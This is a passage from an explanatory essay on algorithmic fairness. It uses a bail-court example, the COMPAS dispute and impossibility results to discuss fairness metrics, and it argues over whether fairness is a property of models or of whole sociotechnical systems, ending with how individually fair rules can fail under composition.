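# Fairness as a property of whole systems: critiques of metrics that assume one population and complete data

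## What fairness metrics measure and what they assume

Algorithmic fairness is a field, rooted mostly in computer science and statistics, that studies whether decisions based on predictions treat people justly. Banks use such predictions when they grant loans, employers when they screen applicants, and courts when they decide who may await trial at home. Much of the field's work has gone into fairness metrics, which are statistics that an analyst computes from decisions and data and compares across groups or individuals to judge whether a way of deciding is fair. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, trace the idea to the 1960s, when specialists in educational testing began to study whether tests were fair as predictors of later performance. The subject has grown fast since about 2016, and so has the number of its critics. Many of them object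 that analysts apply the metrics to a single rule instead of the whole system around it.

### One court, two groups

Suppose a county court must decide whether to detain or release each arrested person until trial. Real judges have more options, such as bail or supervised release, but the literature usually considers only these two. The court buys a risk score, built from facts such as age and prior arrests, and detains everyone whose score passes a cut-off. *Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) defines a decision rule as a mapping from a person's observable features to a decision. The court's cut-off is a decision rule, and a judge's settled habit would be another. The people the court decides about are its subjects. The score's designers trained it to predict a recorded outcome, called the label, which here is a new arrest within two years. A group's base rate is the share of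 its members with that outcome.

Suppose the subjects fall into two groups, A and B, such as two races. Race is a protected characteristic, meaning one that receives special scrutiny for legal or ethical reasons. Suppose also that somebody knows whether each subject would be arrested again if released.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Detained, new arrest would follow release (true positives, TP) | 210 | 210 |
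| Detained, no new arrest would follow (false positives, FP) | 140 | 140 |
| Released, new arrest follows (false negatives, FN) | 90 | 90 |
| Released, no new arrest follows (true negatives, TN) | 160 | 560 |
| All | 600 | 1,000 |

As in medical testing, "positive" here means a prediction of a bad outcome, in this case a new arrest. A false positive is a person the court detains who would not have been arrested again. The true positive rate, TP/(TP+FN), is the share detained among people who would be arrested again. It is 0.70 in both groups, so its complement, the false negative rate (FNR), is 0.30 in both. The false positive rate (FPR), FP/(FP+TN), is the share detained among people who would not be arrested again. It is 0.47 in group A (140 of 300) and 0.20 in group B (140 of 700). The base rates are 0.5 in group A and 0.3 in group B. The groups differ only in the table's true negative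 cell, because group B has 400 more people whom the court releases and who would not be arrested again.

### The standard definitions

Whether this court is fair depends on which ratio one compares.

| Definition | Quantity that must be equal | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share released, (FN+TN)/all | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| Equal opportunity | Share released among those with no new arrest, TN/(TN+FP) | 0.53 | 0.80 |
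| Equalized odds | True positive rate and false positive rate | 0.70 and 0.47 | 0.70 and 0.20 |
| Predictive parity | Share with a new arrest among those detained, TP/(TP+FP) | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Demographic parity means equal rates of favourable decisions across groups, regardless of outcomes. Mitchell and colleagues give several reasons why someone might want it. Release may be better for the subject regardless of what happens later. The outcome data may be poor, or poorer for one group than for the other. The difference in base rates may also be the product of injustice. *Fairness in Machine Learning*, a set of Harvard lecture notes by de Raaij (2026), gives an example of the metric's weakness. If half of each group is qualified, a classifier that is right about everyone in one group and wrong about everyone in the other still satisfies demographic parity.

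American employment regulators have long used a looser version of the same comparison. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. Under the four-fifths rule, which the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) sets out for hiring and similar decisions, agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. If release counts as selection, the court's ratio is 0.42/0.65, or 0.64, which is below that threshold. The rule is part of guidelines that federal agencies adopted in 1978, and its official standing is now in doubt. According to the law firm NT Lakis, the federal personnel office dropped its references to the guidelines on July 31, 2026, after the Justice Department concluded that their framework is inconsistent with Title VII, the federal statute on employment discrimination. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which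 enforces that statute, planned a final rule rescinding its interpretive portions of the guidelines. The National Law Review reported that the rule was projected for November 2026 and its effective date for January 2027.

Equal opportunity and equalized odds, terms that Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nati Srebro introduced in 2016, take the outcome into account. A rule satisfies equal opportunity when people who merit the favourable decision receive it at the same rate in every group. In the bail example, those are the people who will not be arrested again, so equal opportunity means equal false positive rates. It is more often described as equal true positive rates, because the usual example is a bank loan, where the "positive" outcome is repayment and the "positive" decision is granting the loan. Equalized odds is stricter and requires both error rates to match across groups.

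Predictive parity requires the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of people above the cut-off who have the outcome, to be the same in each group. Calibration applies the same idea to every score, so that a score of 7, for example, means the same probability of a new arrest in group A as in group B. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, points out that a calibrated score can still fail predictive parity at a given cut-off, because one group may have more people far above the cut-off and the other more people just over it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the error-rate definitions reflect the view of the subject, who knows what kind of person he is and wants to be treated accordingly. Predictive parity and calibration fit the position of the judge, who has only the score when deciding.

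A rather different proposal, which Cynthia Dwork and her co-authors put forward, does without groups. It starts from a similarity measure d(x, y), a number for how far apart two people are for the purposes of the task at hand. Write M(x) for person x's chance of release. The rule has individual fairness if, for every pair of people,

|M(x) − M(y)| ≤ d(x, y).

The difference between two people's chances of an outcome may not exceed the distance between them. If two defendants are 0.1 apart and one has an 80% chance of release, the other's chance must lie between 70% and 90%. A hard cut-off generally violates this condition, because two nearly identical people on either side of the line are certain to get opposite outcomes. Adding some randomness near the line avoids this. As de Raaij observes, giving everyone the same chance also satisfies the condition, but uselessly. The proposal therefore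 adds a measure of how bad mistakes are, and the designer looks for the rule that minimizes it while respecting every distance.

### The COMPAS dispute

These distinctions became the subject of a public dispute over COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial risk score from Northpointe, now Equivant. In 2016 the newsroom ProPublica obtained the COMPAS scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and matched them to later criminal records. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes ProPublica's method, which counted scores of 5 and above, on a scale of 1 to 10, as higher risk and a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

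Among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had labeled 44.9% of Black defendants higher risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it had given low scores to 47.7% of white defendants and 28.0% of Black defendants. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black people.

Chouldechova gives a simple way to calculate how such a gap can affect penalties. Suppose everyone above the cut-off gets a longer penalty and everyone else a shorter one. Among people who do not reoffend, the group with the higher false positive rate then gets a longer average penalty. The extra length equals the difference between the two penalties times the difference in false positive rates. If the penalties differed by 30 days in jail, ProPublica's figures would mean that Black defendants who did not reoffend spent on average over six days longer in jail than white defendants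 who did not reoffend. The policy is hypothetical; judges in Broward County saw the score but did not have to follow it.

Northpointe replied that ProPublica had picked the wrong test. Among defendants with a higher-risk score, about the same share of each race went on to reoffend (63% of Black and 59% of white defendants in ProPublica's own tables), so the score had predictive parity. Other researchers also found that the score was calibrated. On this view, the score was fair because a given score meant the same thing for Black and white defendants.

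Neither side made serious arithmetic errors, but Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found an important error in how ProPublica assembled the two-year files that many later papers rely on. The base rates below are therefore best read as approximate.

### The impossibility result

Could a better score have satisfied both parties? Chouldechova showed that it could not, so long as base rates differ and prediction is imperfect. The proof takes a few lines. Let p be the base rate in a group of N people. Then pN people have the outcome, and the rule catches a share 1 − FNR of them, which gives pN(1 − FNR) true positives. The PPV fixes how many false positives come with each true positive, namely (1 − PPV)/PPV. Multiply the two, divide by the (1 − p)N people without the outcome, and the result is the false positive rate:

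FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

This identity holds for any rule that detains at least one person who will have the outcome, in any group that contains people with and without it. If two groups share a PPV and an FNR, only the first factor can differ between them, and it depends only on the base rate. In the example court, the PPV is 0.6 and the FNR is 0.3 for both groups, so the last two factors multiply to 0.4/0.6 × 0.7, or 0.47. Group A has a base rate of 0.5, so the first factor is 1 and the false positive rate is 0.47. Group B has a base rate of 0.3, so the first factor is 0.3/0.7 and the false positive rate is 0.20. No adjustment to the score can close that gap while keeping the PPV and FNR equal across the groups.

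In the Broward County data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Chouldechova describes the gap in error rates as a direct consequence of that difference together with predictive parity. They do imply a gap, but the description slightly overstates how much of it they explain. If COMPAS had had the same PPV and false negative rate for Black defendants as for white defendants, the identity would put the Black false positive rate at about 38%. Base rates alone would therefore account for some 15 of the 21 percentage points separating the two groups' false positive rates. The rest is associated with the score's much lower false negative rate among Black defendants.

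Chouldechova sets out the choices for a designer who cannot equalise all three measures across groups. The designer can keep PPV and false positive rates equal and let false negative rates differ. In Broward County, that would have meant missing around 70% of Black reoffenders. The designer can instead keep PPV and false negative rates equal and let false positive rates differ. Or the designer can give up predictive parity, for instance by setting a different cut-off for each race, which she thinks may be preferable in some cases. Wilms and Heitz have since shown that, for a wide class of group metrics, the best compromises between fairness and the decision-maker's own goals all use a separate threshold for each group.

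Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan reached a similar result for scores without a cut-off in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). Unless base rates are equal or prediction is perfect, a score that is calibrated within each group cannot also have the same average across groups both among people with the outcome and among people without it. Mitchell and colleagues note that humans who make predictions face the same trade-off.

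### What the definitions take for granted

ProPublica and Northpointe accepted the same table but disagreed about which ratio to take from it. Most of the definitions above also use this kind of table. Drawing one up requires assumptions that Mitchell and colleagues catalogue at length.

The table describes one decision in isolation. It counts only the releases and detentions made under the court's rule, and leaves out what the police, the prosecutor or the trial judge decide. It also treats each case separately, assuming that detaining one person does not change another's outcome and counting every false positive the same, whoever suffers it.

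Fairness metrics assume one fixed population, made up of the people who come before the court, however they got there. They also assume that the people in the analyst's data represent the people to whom the court will apply the rule.

Fairness metrics that use outcomes assume that every subject has a label, including defendants whom the court detained and who therefore had no chance to be arrested again. They also assume that the label is an acceptable stand-in for the thing of interest, as a new arrest is for a new crime. Demographic parity needs neither assumption because it uses no outcomes. In *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) separate the data that an analyst observes from a "construct space" of meaningful qualities that nobody can observe, and show that different approaches to fairness need different assumptions about how the two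 relate.

Group fairness metrics also assume that each person belongs to a group, that the analyst knows which one, and that these are the right groups to compare. Individual fairness needs no groups, but it assumes a similarity measure instead, which someone must supply before anyone can check the condition.

Finally, the metrics assume that nothing of moral interest happens before or after the decision. The calculation takes the base rates of 0.5 and 0.3 as given, whatever history produced them. It leaves out the effect of three months in jail on a person's job, family or later record. It also leaves out the choice of which options the court has, which could have included a text message reminding the defendant of the court date or the bus fare to get there.

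## The argument that fairness belongs to the whole system

Those omissions matter if a risk score cannot be fair on its own, as Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*. They contend that fairness and justice are properties of social and legal systems, such as employment and criminal justice. Calling a tool within such a system fair, apart from its social context, is therefore a category error, which means ascribing to a thing a kind of property it cannot have. This criticism comes from inside the field, since two of the paper's five authors, Friedler and Venkatasubramanian, also helped write the paper on the unobservable construct space.

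The claim that fairness belongs to the whole system has a strong and a weak version, which are easy to confuse. In the strong version, a model cannot be fair or unfair at all. In the weak version, a model's metrics are not enough to determine whether the system around it is fair. The weak version separates model-level fairness, where one model tested alone satisfies a fairness metric, from system-level fairness, which concerns the final outcomes of all the rules, people and institutions that decide together. Someone who accepts only the weak version can still call a model unfair and blame its developer, while someone who accepts the strong version needs another way to say what is wrong with such a model.

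### Three frames and the framing trap

Selbst and colleagues trace the error to abstraction, which introductory computer science courses typically teach on the first day. To abstract is to describe a system as a box, only by its inputs and outputs. Where one draws the box determines what one ignores, and they describe three ways of drawing it, which they call frames.

In the algorithmic frame, the box holds only the learning algorithm, which is used to find the model that best links people's features to their labels. The analyst judges the model by its accuracy and takes the features and labels as given, often because somebody happened to have access to that data. Selbst and colleagues think that nobody can define fairness in this frame. The data frame adds the features and labels to the box, so the analyst can ask which groups people belong to and whether the labels are biased. The metrics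 in the bail example belong to this frame. The sociotechnical frame adds the people and institutions that act on the model's output. "Sociotechnical" is a term from science and technology studies, a social science field, for systems made up of people and machines.

The framing trap is the failure to model the whole system over which one wants fairness to hold. Selbst and colleagues illustrate it with pretrial risk scores. A score estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or, in some places, to commit a new crime. A judge, who in most jurisdictions receives the score only as a recommendation, then decides whether to release the defendant on their own promise to return, release them on bail, or detain them. People who ask whether the court is fair are asking about these decisions.

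Suppose 80% of defendants in each of groups A and B score below 7, and a vendor guarantees that the groups' release rates will be equal if the court detains everyone who scores 7 or more. The rates can still differ if the judge departs from that rule. She may apply a stricter cut-off of 5 to everyone. If 60% of group A and 70% of group B score below 5, this opens a gap of ten percentage points. Or she may follow every recommendation for group B but also detain one in four of the group A defendants who score below 7. She then releases 60% of group A and 80% of group B, so the impact ratio drops from 1 to 0.75, which fails the four-fifths rule. In both cases, what the vendor measured about the score remains true. How often real judges do either is an empirical question, but because both are possible, an analysis that does not model the judge cannot support a guarantee about the court.

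To decide how much to include within a system's boundary, Selbst and colleagues borrow an idea from the sociologist John Law, who held that engineers of large systems must plan for people and machines together. For example, a mobile phone can make a call only if satellites and chargers work and network companies and regulators do their part. Selbst and colleagues concede that including everything would forfeit the benefits of abstraction. They advise including at least one technical and one social element, and stating which parts a guarantee covers.

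This is sensible advice, but it is hard to reconcile with the strong thesis. If a score cannot be fair because it is only part of the criminal justice system, the same should be true of a court, which is also only a part. The criminal justice system is itself part of a society with schools, employers and a housing market. So either nothing smaller than a society can be fair, or something can be fair even if it is only part of a larger system. A defender of the strong thesis could reply that a court makes decisions and has duties to defendants, whereas a score has no duties to anyone. I think this is the better argument, but it is about who can have duties and has little to do with abstraction.

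### The other four traps

Programmers value reusable code, and this leads to the portability trap. The same method can predict reoffending, loan default or poor performance at work, and some researchers have built a "fair wrapper" to fit around any classifier. But the assumptions behind such tools may hold in one setting and fail in another, even when both are courts. Selbst and colleagues compare this problem to the failure of light bulbs and generators that French engineers designed for West Africa. The equipment failed partly because the engineers had not considered how villagers would share a generator or pay for metered electricity.

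The formalism trap is the belief that a formula can capture the full meaning of fairness. Much of discrimination law concerns procedure. An employer who fires someone because of her race breaks the law, but firing her for another reason may be legal, even though the outcome is the same. The four-fifths rule is also only the first step of a legal argument. The employer may answer that the test is job related and a business necessity, and the applicant may then point to an equally effective test that discriminates less. The meaning of fairness is also politically disputed. *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a handbook chapter, calls it an essentially contested concept, meaning that people who agree on an abstract definition can still disagree about how to realize it. Writing one definition into code therefore takes a side in that dispute.

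A new tool also changes the system it is added to, and designers who overlook this fall into the ripple effect trap. Judges may defer to a score because it looks rigorous, or resist it because a private company made it. A score that measures dangerousness may lead a sentencing court to prioritize incarceration over rehabilitation. The COMPAS questionnaire asked defendants how many of their friends had been arrested, which gave them a reason to lie.

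Finally, the solutionism trap is to assume that the answer involves technology. A designer who starts with a model and works outward never has reason to ask whether anyone should build it. For bail, one alternative to a model is to presume release for everyone charged with a nonviolent crime. Selbst and colleagues suggest that designers go through the traps in reverse order, starting with this one, and be prepared to stop at any point.

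The five traps explain how a true statement about a model can mislead people about a court, but they do not show that the concept of fairness cannot apply to models. The case for the weak thesis is therefore much better than the case for the strong one, and computer scientists who defend metrics tend to accept the weak thesis. In *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations*, Bian and You (2025) argue that researchers underrate well-defined measures, because nobody can use a fairness measure to guide a project without first having one. They also firmly reject the opinion, which they encountered among colleagues and reviewers, that social considerations are not a computer scientist's job.

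### Narayanan on what a discrimination test misses

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, co-wrote a standard textbook on fairness in machine learning and says the work gradually disillusioned him. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2026), he repeats the criticism and adds two arguments of his own.

Narayanan first objects that fairness metrics compare people with one another, and so miss wrongs that everybody suffers alike. Even if ProPublica had found no racial gap in COMPAS, one could still ask whether a state may jail people for crimes they have not committed, or whether defendants can understand and challenge their scores. Vendors of automated hiring tools likewise advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but Narayanan knows of none that has let outsiders test whether the products predict job performance. When journalists at Bavarian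 Broadcasting tried one video interview tool, adding a bookshelf to the background or glasses to the candidate's face raised the score considerably. Such a tool could treat every group equally and still waste everyone's time. Employers use these tools mostly for low-paid work such as retail and call centres.

Michelson (2023), in *Developing a Philosophical Framework for Fair Machine Learning*, gives this distinction a philosophical vocabulary, which he takes from Joel Feinberg. A comparative harm is one that we can identify only by looking at how other people fare. A noncomparative harm is a shortfall from some baseline of well-being. Michelson's example is a market in which several sellers' pricing algorithms learn to keep prices high without any agreement between the sellers. All the customers pay more, so there may be no gap between groups to measure. He proposes to use a measure that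 economists had already developed for simulated markets:

Δ = (π̄ − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ)

Here π̄ is the average profit per firm in the simulation, πᴺ the profit under competition and πᴹ the profit if the firms colluded fully. If those are 170, 100 and 200, then Δ is 0.7, which means profits are 70% of the way from competition to full collusion. The example also bears on the formalism trap, because it shows that looking beyond a single model does not have to mean giving up measurement. Δ is as formal as any fairness metric, but it describes a market, and nobody could compute it by testing one seller's algorithm alone.

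Narayanan's second argument is that a model's statistics have "at best a nebulous relationship" with what happens to people. Officials respond to scores in different ways, and sometimes override them for good moral reasons that the designers left out, such as a defendant's youth. Often the damage comes from the lack of a procedure, such as an appeal, that equal error rates would not supply. In the 2010s, Dutch authorities used an automated system to accuse people of welfare fraud, and the resulting scandal brought down the government in 2021. Narayanan counts it among many cases in which officials relied on flawed data and gave the accused no chance to appeal.

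Narayanan proposes that researchers instead study "algorithmic bureaucracies", meaning whole organizations, public or private, that set policies and apply them to people partly by algorithm. One question is how such an organization decides on its goals. The political scientist Charles Lindblom observed in 1959 that officials usually discover what they value by choosing between concrete policies, but a machine learning system needs an explicit objective at the start. Whoever writes that objective makes policy, perhaps without meaning to. Narayanan believes that organ transplant systems have shifted towards maximizing total benefit in this way, with little public debate.

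Other questions concern harms that designers take for granted. Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various periods in jail. The answers implied that even short detention does such grave harm that no existing risk tool can identify defendants dangerous enough to justify it. If that is right, the choice between equal error rates and calibration matters less than whether courts should detain people based on a score at all. Surveys of hypothetical choices are weak evidence for so large a conclusion, as Narayanan partly concedes when he notes that other methods might give different results. Still, applying a fairness metric would not have revealed the issue.

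Narayanan's title implies the strong thesis, but much of his evidence supports the weak one. He lists cases in which people found a discriminatory model and acted. Amazon scrapped a gender-biased résumé screener, Facebook changed its ad targeting, and a British police force revised a risk tool after complaints that it flagged too many people from poor neighbourhoods. He says such cases are few, but he gives examples rather than a systematic count. In the textbook, he and his co-authors called fairness metrics "at best diagnostics", which implies that the metrics do measure something.

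In *Contemporary Debates in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Nyholm, Kasirzadeh and Zerilli pair his chapter with "Can We Make Algorithms Fair?" by Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face. Although the series pairs opposing viewpoints, Mitchell agrees with him that fairness has no single ideal definition. She holds that people can achieve it only in a context and with respect to something in particular.

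### Claims and claimants

Earlier philosophers looked beyond the single decision without relying on a theory of technology. John Broome's 1990 paper "Fairness" starts from claims. A person has a claim to a good when others owe it to her; its being useful to her is not enough. Broome argues that fairness requires whoever distributes a good to satisfy claims in proportion to their strength.

Whether one person gets a fair share depends on every other claimant, including those missing from the data. Suppose a city has 60 hours of home care a week and two applicants, one with a claim twice as strong as the other's. Their fair shares are 40 hours and 20. Then a third person applies, whom the city had left off its list and whose claim is as strong as the other two combined. The fair shares become 20, 10 and 30, although the first two applicants' circumstances haven't changed. The original division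 was unfair to the third person, but comparing only the first two would not reveal this, because their shares were in proportion to their claims.

When a good cannot be divided and people have equal claims to it, Broome recommends a lottery, because an equal chance partly satisfies each claim. This gives a moral reason for the randomness that individual fairness requires near a cut-off.

Broome's account supports the weak thesis, since an analyst who tests a model on the people in one file may miss some claimants. It also lends the strong thesis a little support, because only people and institutions can owe anybody anything. But the whole that Broome needs is just the set of people with claims to a particular good, and a city can sometimes list them. His account of unfairness is also narrow, which counts against Narayanan's position. If the city gives no care to anyone, it fails all three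 applicants but does not treat them unfairly, because it satisfies their claims equally. A hiring tool that demeans every applicant alike would, in Broome's terms, be wrong for some reason other than unfairness.

### The basic structure and local justice

John Rawls considered a much larger system. The subject of *A Theory of Justice* (1971) is the basic structure of society, which he defines, in a passage Michelson quotes, as "the way in which the major social institutions distribute fundamental rights and duties" and divide the advantages of cooperation. He included the constitution, the economy and the family among these institutions. He also thought that we cannot judge a distribution apart from the system that produced it. In the bail example, this would mean that we cannot call false positive rates of 0.47 and 0.20 just or unjust until we know a great deal about the society in which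 the court sits.

Michelson argues that principles for a basic structure give little help with particular decisions, such as whom a court should release. Rawls's first principle guarantees everyone equal basic liberties, such as freedom of speech, and it is hard to get from there to a cut-off on a risk score. Michelson connects this problem to older complaints about Rawls. Susan Moller Okin charged him with overlooking injustice to women within the family, and G. A. Cohen thought he gave too much room to individual self-interest. Rawls himself had warned that his principles might not suit smaller associations, so the objection applies to researchers who cite him as an authority on decisions he was not writing about.

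Jon Elster's theory of local justice starts with how particular institutions allocate scarce goods and burdens. He asked, for example, which workers a firm should hire and which prisoners a parole board should release. The answers may differ between institutions. Michelson draws on Elster and on Michael Walzer's view that different spheres of life have different principles, and concludes that an analyst should first specify the domain, then list the harms that could arise there, and only then choose a metric for one of them.

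Local justice is a good reply to anyone who thinks that only a whole society can be just. Whether a parole board favours its members' friends matters to prisoners, however unjust the rest of society may be. It is a less good reply to Selbst and colleagues, because a parole board is itself a small system of people, rules and records, which makes Elster's unit of analysis close to their sociotechnical frame. Elster also saw that fair decisions by separate institutions may not produce a fair result overall. In his 1992 book *Local Justice* he imagined a person whom one institution after another turns away purely by bad luck, while no institution is responsible for making up for the others.

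### Metrics as evidence of unfairness

In *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, Fleisher argues that metrics are evidence about whether a system is fair, not definitions of fairness. He first argues that no metric is necessary or sufficient for fairness, meaning that a system can fail any given metric and still be fair, or satisfy it and still be unfair.

He uses an example from the philosopher Brian Hedden to argue against necessity. Each of 40 people receives a coin at random and goes to one of two rooms, also at random. The coins are biased, and each is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. The predictor reads the label and predicts heads if the number is above 0.5. The table shows the result if the coins land heads exactly as often as expected from their labels.

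| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Labels on the coins | 12 at 0.75, 8 at 0.125 | 10 at 0.6, 10 at 0.4 |
| Predicted heads | 12 | 10 |
| Predicted heads, lands tails (false positives) | 3 | 4 |
| All coins that land tails | 10 | 10 |
| False positive rate | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.75 | 0.60 |

The predictor treats nobody in either room unfairly, yet it fails demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity. Half the coins land heads in each room, so unequal base rates don't explain these failures. The predictor satisfies only one standard metric, calibration, which Hedden considers the only one that fairness requires. Some critics reply that the example is irrelevant because real models assess people using other people's records. Fleisher thinks the example is easy to repair by supposing that the coins come from factory runs and that each coin's label is based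 on how others from its run have landed.

Fleisher does not think that calibration is necessary for fairness either. Suppose a city must decide which houses to clear of lead paint, and Black homeowners' houses are more likely to have it. Leaving the paint in a house may poison a child and clearing it is cheap, so the city gives every house the maximum score. Among houses with that score, those owned by Black families are more likely to contain lead than those owned by white families, so the score is not calibrated. But the city clears every house, so no one has reason to object.

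Calibration is not sufficient for fairness either. Benjamin Eva describes a bank that scores applicants only by postcode. Within each postcode, Black and white applicants default at similar rates, so the score is calibrated. But the bank chose this method to exclude Black applicants, who live mostly in the poorer postcodes.

Fleisher thinks that a failed metric is evidence of unfairness in the way that fingerprints on a murder weapon are evidence of guilt. The fingerprints are neither necessary nor sufficient for guilt, since a murderer can wear gloves and a thief can steal an innocent owner's knife. The strength of the evidence from a metric depends on what we would expect a fair system to produce in the circumstances. If a credit score is meant to help borrowers judge their own finances, we would expect it to be calibrated. If repayment rates also differ between groups, we would expect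 unequal false positive rates, so we learn nothing new from finding them. In the COMPAS case, he holds that calibration is some evidence of fairness but that the gap in false positive rates outweighs it, because wrongful detention is so serious.

Treating metrics as evidence also explains why building them into a model as constraints can be a mistake. The example court could equalize false positive rates by detaining about 187 more people from group B who would not be arrested again. This would raise group B's rate from 0.20 to 0.47, but the 140 people in group A whom the court needlessly detains would still be in jail. Fleisher calls this "news management" because the court has changed the evidence without changing what it was evidence of.

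I find this the most convincing account of what metrics do, but it does not settle disputes like the one between ProPublica and Northpointe. People who disagree about what a fair court would look like will also disagree about what its statistics should be. Someone who thinks a court must accept existing base rates will expect a gap in false positive rates even from a fair court. Fleisher thinks the difference in base rates is a product of injustice, so he still sees the gap as a sign that something is wrong, though perhaps not with the score.

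### Whether a model can be unfair

Fleisher also gives what may be the best argument for the strong thesis, though he does not use it for that purpose. In a case he adapts from Clinton Castro, a calibrated score flags defendants at high risk of violence, and men have a higher false positive rate than women. Men who are wrongly flagged have a serious complaint if the court jails everyone with a flag, but none if it offers them free anger management counselling instead. The model and its statistics are the same in both cases, and only the court's use of the score differs. Fleisher uses such cases against researchers who distinguish an algorithm's "intrinsic" bias from the injustice of the system around it, and who think that a metric such as calibration captures that bias.

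We can still call a model unfair when its fairness depends on how it is used, just as we can call a medicine safe when its safety depends on the dose and the patient. An admissions model that is accurate about white applicants and picks Black applicants at random is unfair for deciding admissions, and we can say so without studying the rest of the university. This fits the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, which gives the term "algorithmic fairness" no special moral meaning and uses it for debates about when using an algorithm in some context is fair in the ordinary sense. *The Authority of “Fair” in Machine Learning* (2017) had also treated fairness as dependent on context, while allowing people to ask about the fairness of a system, an approach or a result.

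The strong thesis is therefore right that a model with no specified use is neither fair nor unfair. Selbst and colleagues may have meant no more than this, since they object to applying the word "fair" to technology "separate from a social context". But once we specify a use, a model can be unfair for that use. Showing that it is fair is harder, because its fairness depends on what everyone else in the system does.

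### Who answers for a part

A practical objection to the strong thesis is that if only the whole system can be unfair, everyone in it has an excuse. The vendor can say that the judge decides, the judge can say that she relied on the score, and the legislature can say that it merely authorized both. Narayanan reports that something like this already happens when vendors sell their tools with a promise of full automation and then, when errors come to light, point to fine print requiring a human to always make the final decision. Such a vendor could also cite Selbst and colleagues to argue that fairness is not a property of its product. Michelson reports a related criticism by Sina Fazelpour and Zachary Lipton that ideal standards of fairness often fail to specify what present decision-makers are responsible for.

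Under the weak thesis, nobody has this excuse. We can hold a developer responsible for a score that works badly for one group, a court for how its judges use the score, and a legislature for offering judges only jail or release. Stating what a guarantee covers also helps. When a vendor promises equal release rates only if judges follow the score, the court knows it must check whether they do.

Some responsibilities are still hard to assign. In 2016 Amazon said it chose neighbourhoods for free same-day delivery on the basis of cost and efficiency. A Bloomberg investigation found that Black residents were less than half as likely as white residents to live in an area with the service. Narayanan suspects that the company's data reflected a long history of segregation and unequal incomes, and he considers the result unjust. But he does not think we can use any definition of fairness to work out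 how much of that history Amazon has to make up for. He would leave this to democratic politics, though he acknowledges that redistribution is unpopular with the American public.

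## How fair components can make an unfair system

In the framing trap, a vendor's guarantee about a risk score failed because the judge did not follow the score's recommendations. A guarantee can also fail when everyone does what they promised. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) proved that decision rules that are each fair on their own can produce unfair outcomes under composition, when they are combined so that what happens to a person depends on more than one of them. Most of the paper's results concern individual fairness and assume that the right distances between people are already known, so the failures below do not come from a poor similarity measure.

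### Two advertisers and one space

Suppose a web page has room for one advertisement, and an employer and a grocery delivery service both want it. Ana and Ruth, who are equally suited to the job, visit the page. The employer bids on each with probability 0.5. Their distance for this task is 0 and their chances are the same, so the employer's rule is individually fair. The grocer bids on Ana with probability 0.8 and on Ruth with probability 0.2, because Ana buys far more food online. The grocer's rule is also fair, provided their distance as grocery shoppers is at least 0.6.

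The grocer pays more, so it wins whenever both bid. Ana therefore sees the job ad only if the grocer stays out and the employer bids, which has probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. For Ruth, the probability is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. Their chances of seeing the job ad should have been the same, but they differ by 0.30.

The employer cannot avoid this by choosing a different bid. Write a and r for the grocer's chances of bidding on Ana and Ruth, and p for the employer's chance of bidding, which individual fairness requires to be the same for both. The gap in seeing the job ad is

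(1 − r)p − (1 − a)p = p(a − r).

It is zero only if the employer never bids or the grocer treats the two women alike. Otherwise, the grocer's preferences affect a task to which they are irrelevant.

Dwork and Ilvento's Theorem 1 holds for any method of breaking ties between competing tasks. For any two tasks whose similarity measures are nontrivial, meaning that each puts some pair of people at a distance strictly between 0 and 1, there are individually fair rules for them that become unfair when the tasks compete. A coin toss between the grocer and the employer, for instance, would only halve the gap, leaving Ana with a 0.30 chance of seeing the job ad and Ruth with a 0.45 chance.

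The theorem establishes that such rules exist, but not how common they are. Dwork and Ilvento simulated 100 students and two events at the same hour, a free pizza lunch and a seminar, each with its own fair rule for sending invitations. When pizza always took priority, about 20% of pairs of students had chances of a seminar invitation that differed by more than the distance between them allowed. The worst pair exceeded its limit by 0.39 on average. Tossing a coin instead made the excesses smaller but produced them for both events. The simulation shows that the problem need not be rare, but it is weak evidence of the problem's size in real life because the students were invented and their taste for pizza was unrelated to their interest in seminars.

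In their repair, RandomizeThenClassify, the platform first draws one task at random, with the same odds for everybody, and then runs that task's rule. With even odds, Ana and Ruth each see the job ad with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. This works in general because the draw multiplies everyone's chance of a given outcome by the same number, which can only shrink the gaps between people's chances. The advertisers don't need to cooperate or change anything.

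This repair often leaves the ad space empty. If the draw selects the employer and the employer does not bid, the platform shows nothing, even when the grocer would have paid. Ana's chance of seeing any ad falls from 0.90 to 0.65, and Ruth's falls from 0.60 to 0.35. In the simulation, the repair removed about half of the expected benefit of the invitations, or about 40% after Dwork and Ilvento raised every student's chances by 10% to compensate. A business that depends on advertising is unlikely to adopt the repair voluntarily. Sometimes it is better to remove the competition. If a school offers free breakfast at the same hour as an exam preparation class, hungry students will miss the class, so the school can put the breakfast in a bag for them to take along.

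### What happens to real job ads

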